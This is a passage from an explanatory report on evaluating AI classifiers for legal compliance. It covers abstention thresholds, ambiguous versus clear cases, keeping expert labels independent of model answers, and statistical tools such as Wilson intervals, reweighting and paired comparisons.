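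*Deterministic Fuzzy Triage for Legal Compliance Classification and Evidence Retrieval* (Atri, 2026) presents a system built on this principle. It uses RoBERTa, a very small model by today's standards, but the method would work with any classifier that produces a score. The system scores how well a contract clause matches a rule. It marks the clause non-compliant if the score is below a lower threshold and compliant if it is above an upper one, and a human reviews everything in between. Atri's example of a clause that needs review is a promise to prevent inappropriate access to sensitive information "where feasible", which is too vague to show that a firm meets American rules on health records.

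To set the thresholds, Atri tried a 20-by-20 grid of values on validation data, which are cases set aside for tuning. Of the pairs with an error of at most 2% on the cases the system decided, Atri kept the one with the highest coverage. On the final test, the system decided 96% to 99% of clauses automatically, depending on how Atri had trained it.

### What the 2% limit let through

Only about 0.6% of the clauses were positive, the class the system is supposed to find. The paper describes a positive in one place as a clause that gives enough evidence of compliance and in another as a clause that carries a particular risk, so it isn't clear whether missing one would cause a false alarm or leave a violation undetected.

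Atri trained one version of the classifier with no extra weight on positives and another with each positive weighted 200 times as heavily. The table compares them with a program that always answers "negative". The recall figures are from before any abstention.

| | Positives found (recall) | Error with no abstention | Coverage | Error among decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "negative" | 0% | 0.6% | 100% | 0.6% |
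| Unweighted version | 20.0% | 0.90% | 98.6% | 1.15% |
| Weighted version | 97.5% | 3.02% | 96.6% | 3.18% |

The program that always answers "negative" meets the 2% limit at full coverage because positives are rare, but it finds none of them. The unweighted version also meets the limit, although it misses four in five positives. Only the weighted version breaks the limit, because it flags many negatives. In 10,000 clauses, it would find 58 or 59 of the 60 positives and wrongly flag about 280 negatives. A lawyer could check those flags in a few days.

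Tuning to a 2% error limit also did not guarantee that the limit would hold on new data. The weighted version made no errors on the validation clauses it decided, but got 3.18% wrong on the test. The unweighted version's error rate rose from 0.17% to 1.15%. The search may have picked thresholds that happened to suit the validation clauses, or the test clauses may have been different.

Abstaining didn't reduce the number of errors. Per 10,000 clauses, the unweighted version would make 90 errors if it decided every clause. With the thresholds, it would refer 140 clauses to a human and make about 113 errors on the rest. Referring clauses can't add errors by itself, so the thresholds must also have changed some of the answers. Atri acknowledges that the system does not yet beat a single threshold, but argues that the review band is still useful because a firm can build its workflow around it.

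A better limit would apply to each class separately. For positives, it has to measure the share of actual positives that the classifier dismisses without a human seeing them. Measuring errors only among the classifier's "negative" answers isn't enough, because a program that always answers "negative" is wrong on only 0.6% of those. If a firm allowed errors on at most 5% of positives and 5% of negatives, the weighted version would pass before any abstention, with errors on 2.5% of positives and about 3% of negatives. The unweighted version and the program that always answers "negative" would fail. Atri lists limits on missed positives as future work.

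Clear cases also need their own error limits. Suppose two classifiers each decide 900 clear and 100 ambiguous cases, and the limit on overall error is 2%. The first makes no errors on the clear cases but disagrees with the reference label on 30 ambiguous ones, so its error is 3% and it fails. The second gets 16 clear cases wrong but disagrees on only three ambiguous ones because it has learned the labelling panel's habits, so its error is 1.9% and it passes. A firm that wants to automate its clear cases would wrongly choose the second unless it set separate limits for clear violations and clear compliant cases.

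### Referring the right cases

Abstention can raise reported accuracy without improving any decision. The earlier classifier gets 760 of 800 clear cases right and matches the label on 120 of 200 ambiguous ones. The table compares it with a version that refers all the ambiguous cases to a lawyer, and with one that decides the ambiguous cases but refers 200 clear ones chosen no better than at random.

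| | Decides everything | Refers 200 ambiguous cases | Refers 200 clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy among decided cases | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Errors left among decided clear cases | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| Ambiguous cases decided without a lawyer | 200 | 0 | 200 |

The version that refers the ambiguous cases appears 7 points more accurate, but it gives the same answers as before in the cases it still decides, including the same 40 errors. Referring those cases may be an excellent idea, since a lawyer now makes 200 choices that the law leaves open. However, the higher accuracy isn't evidence that the classifier has become better at applying rules. Xu guards against such misleading gains by reporting the main error rates as shares of a fixed set of cases, whether or not a system decided them all.

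The version that refers clear cases has the same coverage as the one that refers ambiguous cases, but it wastes most of its reviewers' time. It would have classified 190 of the 200 cases it refers correctly, so at 15 minutes a case, reviewers spend 50 hours finding ten errors. Meanwhile, 200 ambiguous cases go through without review. The evaluator could show this difference by reporting coverage separately for clear and ambiguous cases. The version that refers ambiguous cases would cover 100% of clear cases and 0% of ambiguous ones, while the version that refers clear cases would cover 75% and 100%.

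Even the estimate of ten corrections depends on perfect reviewers. If reviewers get 5% of clear cases wrong by oversight, they will correct nine or ten of the classifier's errors and change about as many right answers to wrong ones. This is a good reason to treat human review as part of the system under test, as *READY or Not* does. A reviewer with as little time per case as the recruiter with 600 rankings a day might just sign off on the classifier's answers.

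### Ambiguity collapse

Another argument for referral, which has little to do with accuracy, is that choosing between defensible readings of a law is partly a choice about values, such as how much protection job applicants should get. When a judge or regulator makes that choice, people know who made it, can read the reasons and can often appeal. A classifier's output of "compliant" involves the same choice but looks like a finding of fact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies just one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the process by which people would normally argue about its meaning.

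In the lawsuit behind the trampoline example, an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT whether installing an in-ground trampoline could count as landscaping. ChatGPT said yes but didn't mention the competing meanings of "landscaping" on which the dispute depended. Gur-Arieh and colleagues find a similar problem in the Iowa library screening. The Bible is a borderline case under the law because some passages allude to sex acts, but a "yes" or "no" doesn't show that. They also cite a study of the US tax authority's automated assistant, which asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense is "necessary". A taxpayer may rely on the assistant's answer and only later learn that the courts disagree.

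More accurate or more consistent models would not fully answer this objection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that if every model chose the same reading, the choice would be harder to notice, because agreement would make that reading look like the only possible one. Scale makes this worse, because one lawyer's view of "effective" oversight affects a few clients, while a popular compliance checker could spread a single view to thousands of firms before any court has considered the question.

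One objection to a "borderline" result is that organisations still have to act. A firm must decide whether to launch its recruitment software on Monday, and the result doesn't settle that. Courts can sometimes decline to rule on a question that isn't yet ripe, but a compliance office with a launch date can rarely put off its decision. While a lawyer considers the software, the firm must either keep it off, which treats it as a violation for the time being, or leave it on, which treats it as compliant. Platforms that moderate millions of posts also couldn't send every doubtful one to a person.

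Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept much of this. They write that people and institutions settle ambiguous terms all the time, and that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They object to settling those terms without an identifiable person, stated reasons or a way to contest the result. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it first seems, because a firm can get its decision without leaving the choice to the classifier.

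In the recruiter case, the classifier could report that the answer depends on what "effectively" requires and set out both readings. The firm's head of compliance could then adopt one as policy, such as the reading that a reviewer must have at least two minutes per applicant, and record why. The classifier could apply that policy to the next thousand cases without referring any of them. The law would still be ambiguous, but the firm's policy would be clear, and a rejected applicant's lawyer would know whose decision to challenge.

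This works only if someone notices that a question is open. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content moderation system that runs each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the policy's writers, who can clarify it. This will catch some ambiguous cases, but not those on which a model gives the same answer however the policy is worded. It will also refer some clear cases on which the model's answer changes only because it is sensitive to wording.

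## Designing and reporting an evaluation by case clarity

Evaluators can inflate a classifier's score by labeling a case ambiguous after the classifier gets it wrong, or by showing experts the classifier's verdict before they give their own. Recording the experts' verdicts and clarity labels before running the classifier prevents both mistakes.

1. Collect the cases and write down the rule for sorting them into strata, before running any model.
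2. Have experts sort and label the cases without seeing any model's answers.
3. Draw enough violations and enough compliant cases from each stratum.
4. Run the classifier and score each stratum separately.
5. Weight the results by the case mix expected in use.

### Keeping the experts away from the model's answers

The sorting rule might count a case as clear if three experts agree on it independently, or if they agree after reading each other's reasons. The rule must be fixed at this stage so that nobody can change it later. *From a Word-Level Dictionary to Sentence-Level Semantics* (2026), a study of grievances in online posts, follows this practice by fixing its collection of sentences before scoring any of them. It also bases claims about the whole collection only on a random or reweighted sample. Legal evaluators who have searched for extra violations need the same restriction.

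*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) shows why the experts should not see a model's answers. In its experiment, 410 crowdworkers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. GPT-4 (2023) had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against the majority labels of people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when scored against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The suggestions did not save time.

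Showing annotators the model's suggestions would also distort how cases are sorted by clarity. The share of GPT-4's tags that all five annotators of a quotation chose rose from 8% when they worked without suggestions to 38% when the screen highlighted those tags in advance. In a legal test that treats unanimous cases as clear, such a shift would move ambiguous cases into the clear stratum, with the model's own answers as their labels. Lawyers may be harder to sway than crowdworkers, but Schroeder and colleagues did not test experts. *Standardised Transparent Orthopaedic Reporting and Modelling for AI (STORM‐AI)*, a guideline for studies of AI in orthopaedics, already calls for disclosing whether the people who set the reference standard could see the model's output.

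*Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (appliedAI Institute for Europe, 2026) is the largest attempt so far to classify real companies under the AI Act. Five language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, voted on the risk class of German AI startups. Two reviewers then checked each result, knowing what the models had chosen. The final labels matched the models' vote for 501 of 559 startups (89.6%). The reviewers moved 57 startups to a lower risk class and only one to a higher class, so the models' vote appears to have missed none of the 142 high-risk startups. The models may just be cautious, since their vote also flagged 49 of the 270 low-risk startups as high-risk. But the results would look the same if the reviewers had too readily accepted wrong "low-risk" verdicts.

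### How many clear cases a test needs

Even with independent labels, a classifier that makes no errors on 142 cases could still have a true error rate of about 2.1%. A classifier with a true error rate of p gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators can usually rule out any rate that would give such a run a probability below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, which is 2.1% for 142 cases. Showing that the true rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases without an error, because a classifier that errs 1% of the time has only a 4.9% chance of getting 300 right in a row.

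Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule also applies to subgroups, such as patients of one age or sex. In a compliance test, each class of clear case is a subgroup, so the evaluator needs 300 clear violations to show that the classifier misses fewer than 1% of them, and another 300 clear compliant cases to show that it wrongly flags fewer than 1% of those.

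A good classifier can easily fail this test. One with a true error rate of 0.5% will classify 300 cases without an error only 22% of the time. An evaluator who wants to allow one error and still show an error rate below 1% needs about 475 cases.

The cases also have to be independent. If an evaluator words each of 100 cases in three ways, and the classifier always treats the three versions alike, the test has only 100 independent results and the limit is 3%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when calculating uncertainty. It also cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

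### The Wilson interval

The 3/n rule works only for a perfect score. For other scores, evaluators usually calculate a 95% margin of error as 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the measured accuracy. With 70% accuracy on 60 ambiguous cases, the margin is about 12 percentage points either way.

The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 100%. At exactly 100%, a(1 − a) is zero, so the margin is zero however small the test. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked the formula on simulated tests with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The researchers recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval.

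The Wilson interval contains every true accuracy that could plausibly have produced the measured one. It calculates the margin from each candidate accuracy instead of the measured accuracy, so the margin doesn't vanish at 100%. Its limits are:

(a + z²/2n ± z√(a(1 − a)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a perfect score on n cases, the lower limit simplifies to n/(n + 3.84). ComplianceAgent's 80% figure comes from its score of 15 out of 15, which gives 15/18.84. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault also give intervals for each class, with lower limits of 72% for the ten violations and 57% for the five compliant texts.

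If a classifier gets all 300 of 300 cases right, the lower limit of the Wilson interval is 98.7%, slightly below the 99% from the 3/n rule. The 3/n rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the Wilson interval splits it between both. Raising the Wilson limit to 99% would take about 380 cases without an error.

For 42 correct answers on 60 ambiguous cases, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 80%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take more than 300 ambiguous cases. The extra cases are rarely worth the money, because each label is only one panel's choice between defensible answers. Most firms would do better to spend the money on additional clear violations.

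These intervals describe how accurate a classifier would be on a wider population of similar cases. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls this generalized accuracy and distinguishes it from accuracy on the fixed test. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed test without differing significantly on the wider population. A firm choosing a classifier for next year's cases needs to know its generalized accuracy.

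### Reweighting to the case mix in use

Suppose a classifier gets 291 of 300 clear cases right (97%) and matches the label on 42 of 60 ambiguous ones (70%). Its accuracy on the whole test is 92.5%, but ambiguous cases make up a sixth of the test and only a tenth of the firm's work. Weighting each group of cases by its share of the firm's work gives an accuracy of 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 70% = 94.3%.

The variance of this estimate is the sum of the strata's variances, each multiplied by the square of its weight:

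variance = 0.9² × (0.97 × 0.03)/300 + 0.1² × (0.7 × 0.3)/60 = 0.000114

The square root is 0.0107, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2 points. The 12-point margin on ambiguous cases adds little to this total because those cases have a weight of only one tenth.

The weights are estimates too. If the firm sorted a random sample of 200 of its own cases and found 20 ambiguous, the true share of ambiguous cases could be from about 7% to 15%. Allowing for this widens the margin from 2.1 to 2.4 points.

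Using someone else's case mix could cause a much larger error. In a 2026 study, appliedAI Institute for Europe could not settle the risk class of 69 of the 628 startups it examined (11%), partly because facts were missing. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), which was based on drafts of the law, found the class unclear for 40% of the systems it studied. Neither figure is therefore a clean measure of ambiguity. If 11% of cases were ambiguous, this classifier's overall accuracy would be 94.0%, and if 40% were, it would be 86.2%.

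### A results table

The table shows a fuller report for the same invented classifier. The percentages in brackets are Wilson intervals for the error rates.

| Stratum | Case mix in use | Missed violations | False alarms | Expert agreement | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 3 of 100 (1% to 8%) | 6 of 200 (1% to 6%) | 98% | 12 of 300 |
| Ambiguous | 10% | 6 of 20 (15% to 52%) | 12 of 40 (18% to 45%) | 65% | 27 of 60 |

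The case mix column gives the weights for an overall figure, and a firm with different work should replace them with its own. The missed violations column matters most to a firm that wants to automate clear cases. Here the classifier may miss as many as 8% of clear violations, which readers can't infer from the 97% accuracy. The false alarms column shows how much needless work the firm's lawyers can expect. In the ambiguous row, both error columns count mismatches with the panel's label, which may not be mistakes.

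Expert agreement is the share of cases on which another lawyer, who took no part in the sorting, chose the reference label. If it were well below 100% on the clear cases, the sorting would be suspect. On the ambiguous cases, it is a baseline for the classifier, whose 70% is about as good as the lawyer's 65%.

The abstentions column shows whether the classifier refers the right cases. This classifier refers 4% of the clear cases and 45% of the ambiguous ones. The error columns include its provisional answers on referred cases, so it can't lower its error rates by referring more. If a product gives no answer when it abstains, the evaluator can calculate a worst case by counting every abstention as an error. *Indeterminate results*, the EQUATOR Network's page of advice on reporting medical research, gives an example in which researchers evaluating appendicitis tests counted indeterminate results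 as negative, and therefore as errors, when the patient had appendicitis.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013) found that studies of medical tests often overlook inconclusive results. The 89.6% accuracy in the startup study likewise excludes the 69 startups that nobody could classify.

This classifier has the same error rate on violations and compliant cases, so its reweighted accuracy is 94.3% whatever share of the firm's cases are violations. Equal error rates would be unusual. Suppose it had instead missed nine of the 100 clear violations and raised no false alarms. Its accuracy on the clear test cases would still be 97%. But if only 2% of the firm's clear cases are violations, its accuracy on clear cases in use would be 99.8%, even though it would miss 9% of the clear violations. An evaluator who includes extra violations in a test therefore needs a separate weight for each class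 in each stratum.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same cases

Suppose a rival classifier gets 282 of the same 300 clear cases right, or 94%, a difference of 3 points. If the evaluator had tested the classifiers on separate sets of 300 cases, the margin of error on that difference would be 3.3 points, too large to rule out that they were equally good. Because both were tested on the same cases, the evaluator can compare them case by case.

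| | Rival right | Rival wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 281 | 10 |
| Classifier wrong | 1 | 8 |

The original classifier and its rival were both right or both wrong on 289 cases, so those cases do not show which is more accurate. On the other 11, the original was right ten times and the rival once. If the two were equally accurate, each of these 11 cases would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen about 1.2% of the time. This is good evidence that the original classifier is more accurate on clear cases.

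*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question. The gain in precision depends on the classifiers tending to make errors on the same cases. If one classifier had made 18 errors and the other 9, with no case in common, they would have differed on 27 cases, and an 18 to 9 split could easily be chance.

Language models can give different answers when asked the same question again, which adds noise to an evaluation. In an example from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), averaging repeated answers reduced the standard error of a paired comparison from 4 points to between 1 and 2.

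On ambiguous cases, the evaluator can compare the classifiers' distances from the experts' votes in the same way, case by case.

### The cost of expert labels

This kind of evaluation is expensive because experts have to label the cases. Bowyer and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 million for labelling CUAD, a collection of 510 contracts, or about $3,900 per contract. Judging one short case is much quicker than marking up a contract, but finding enough ambiguous cases still takes many hours. If one case in ten is ambiguous, experts have to sort about 600 random cases to find 60 ambiguous ones. If three experts each spend 15 minutes on every case, that takes 450 hours in total.

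It takes less expert time to have two experts label every case and a third review only the cases on which they disagree. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels text for clues about the speaker, similarly has an expert re-examine only a disputed subset. At the error and disagreement rates in the earlier example with three experts, the third expert would review about 77 of the 600 cases, and the total time would fall to about 320 hours. However, more ambiguous cases would be placed in the clear stratum. They would make up about 7% of the cases on which the first two experts agreed, compared with 5% if all three had to agree.

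The evaluator also has to decide how to divide a fixed number of labels between the strata. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes dividing them in proportion to stratum size or giving more to strata with greater uncertainty. For the classifier above, dividing 360 labels in proportion to size would mean labeling 324 clear cases and 36 ambiguous ones. The margin on overall accuracy would hardly change, at 2.2 points, but the margin on ambiguous cases would grow from 12 points to 15. A firm that needs only the overall figure can therefore use proportional division, but one that needs a figure for each stratum has to make sure the smaller stratum gets enough labels.

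### A disputed border between the strata

Lawyers will disagree about which cases are ambiguous, so the clear-case figure depends on a debatable choice. The reweighted overall figure doesn't have this weakness. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses the same kind of estimate with strata based on a model's confidence, and points out that it works even if that confidence is badly calibrated. The evaluator only needs to sample at random within each stratum and use the right weights. Similarly, experts who put some cases in the wrong stratum will not bias the overall figure, as long as the evaluator uses the same sorting to work out the weights.

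Evaluators can fix the clear-case figure by grading clarity on a scale instead of sorting cases into clear and ambiguous. Suppose five experts label 360 cases, and a classifier gets the following results.

| Experts' votes | Cases | Classifier matches the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 200 | 98% |
| 4 to 1 | 100 | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 60 | 70% |

Clear-case accuracy is 98% if only unanimous cases count as clear, and 96.3% if 4 to 1 cases count too. A reader who would draw the line between clear and ambiguous cases differently can see that the choice makes little difference here. If accuracy on 4 to 1 cases were 75%, the choice would matter a great deal, and the evaluator should report both figures.

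Grading clarity requires more experts per case, and a firm that wants to automate clear cases still has to choose a cutoff. Statistical models can produce finer grades, but they need more assumptions and may measure something other than clarity. NIST used such a model to estimate how difficult each question in a science test was for 22 language models. The estimates correlated only weakly with the question writers' own difficulty ratings. Grades based on how often models get legal cases wrong would probably measure how difficult the cases are for models rather than how clear they are.

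### Chance findings in small strata

Dividing a test into more groups creates more chances to find a difference that isn't real. An evaluator who compares two classifiers for each combination of two strata, two classes and five areas of law makes 20 comparisons. If the classifiers are equally good, the comparisons are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for comparing language models, reanalysed a public comparison of several models. A third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

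The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for 20 comparisons is 0.25%. This makes real differences harder to detect. The 10 to 1 split above had a probability of 1.2%, so it would count as a finding if it were the only comparison, but not as one of 20. It is therefore better to name one main comparison before running any model, such as missed violations on clear cases, and test it at the full 5%. The evaluator can still look for patterns in the other groups, but has to use new cases to confirm any patterns found, which means paying for more expert labels.
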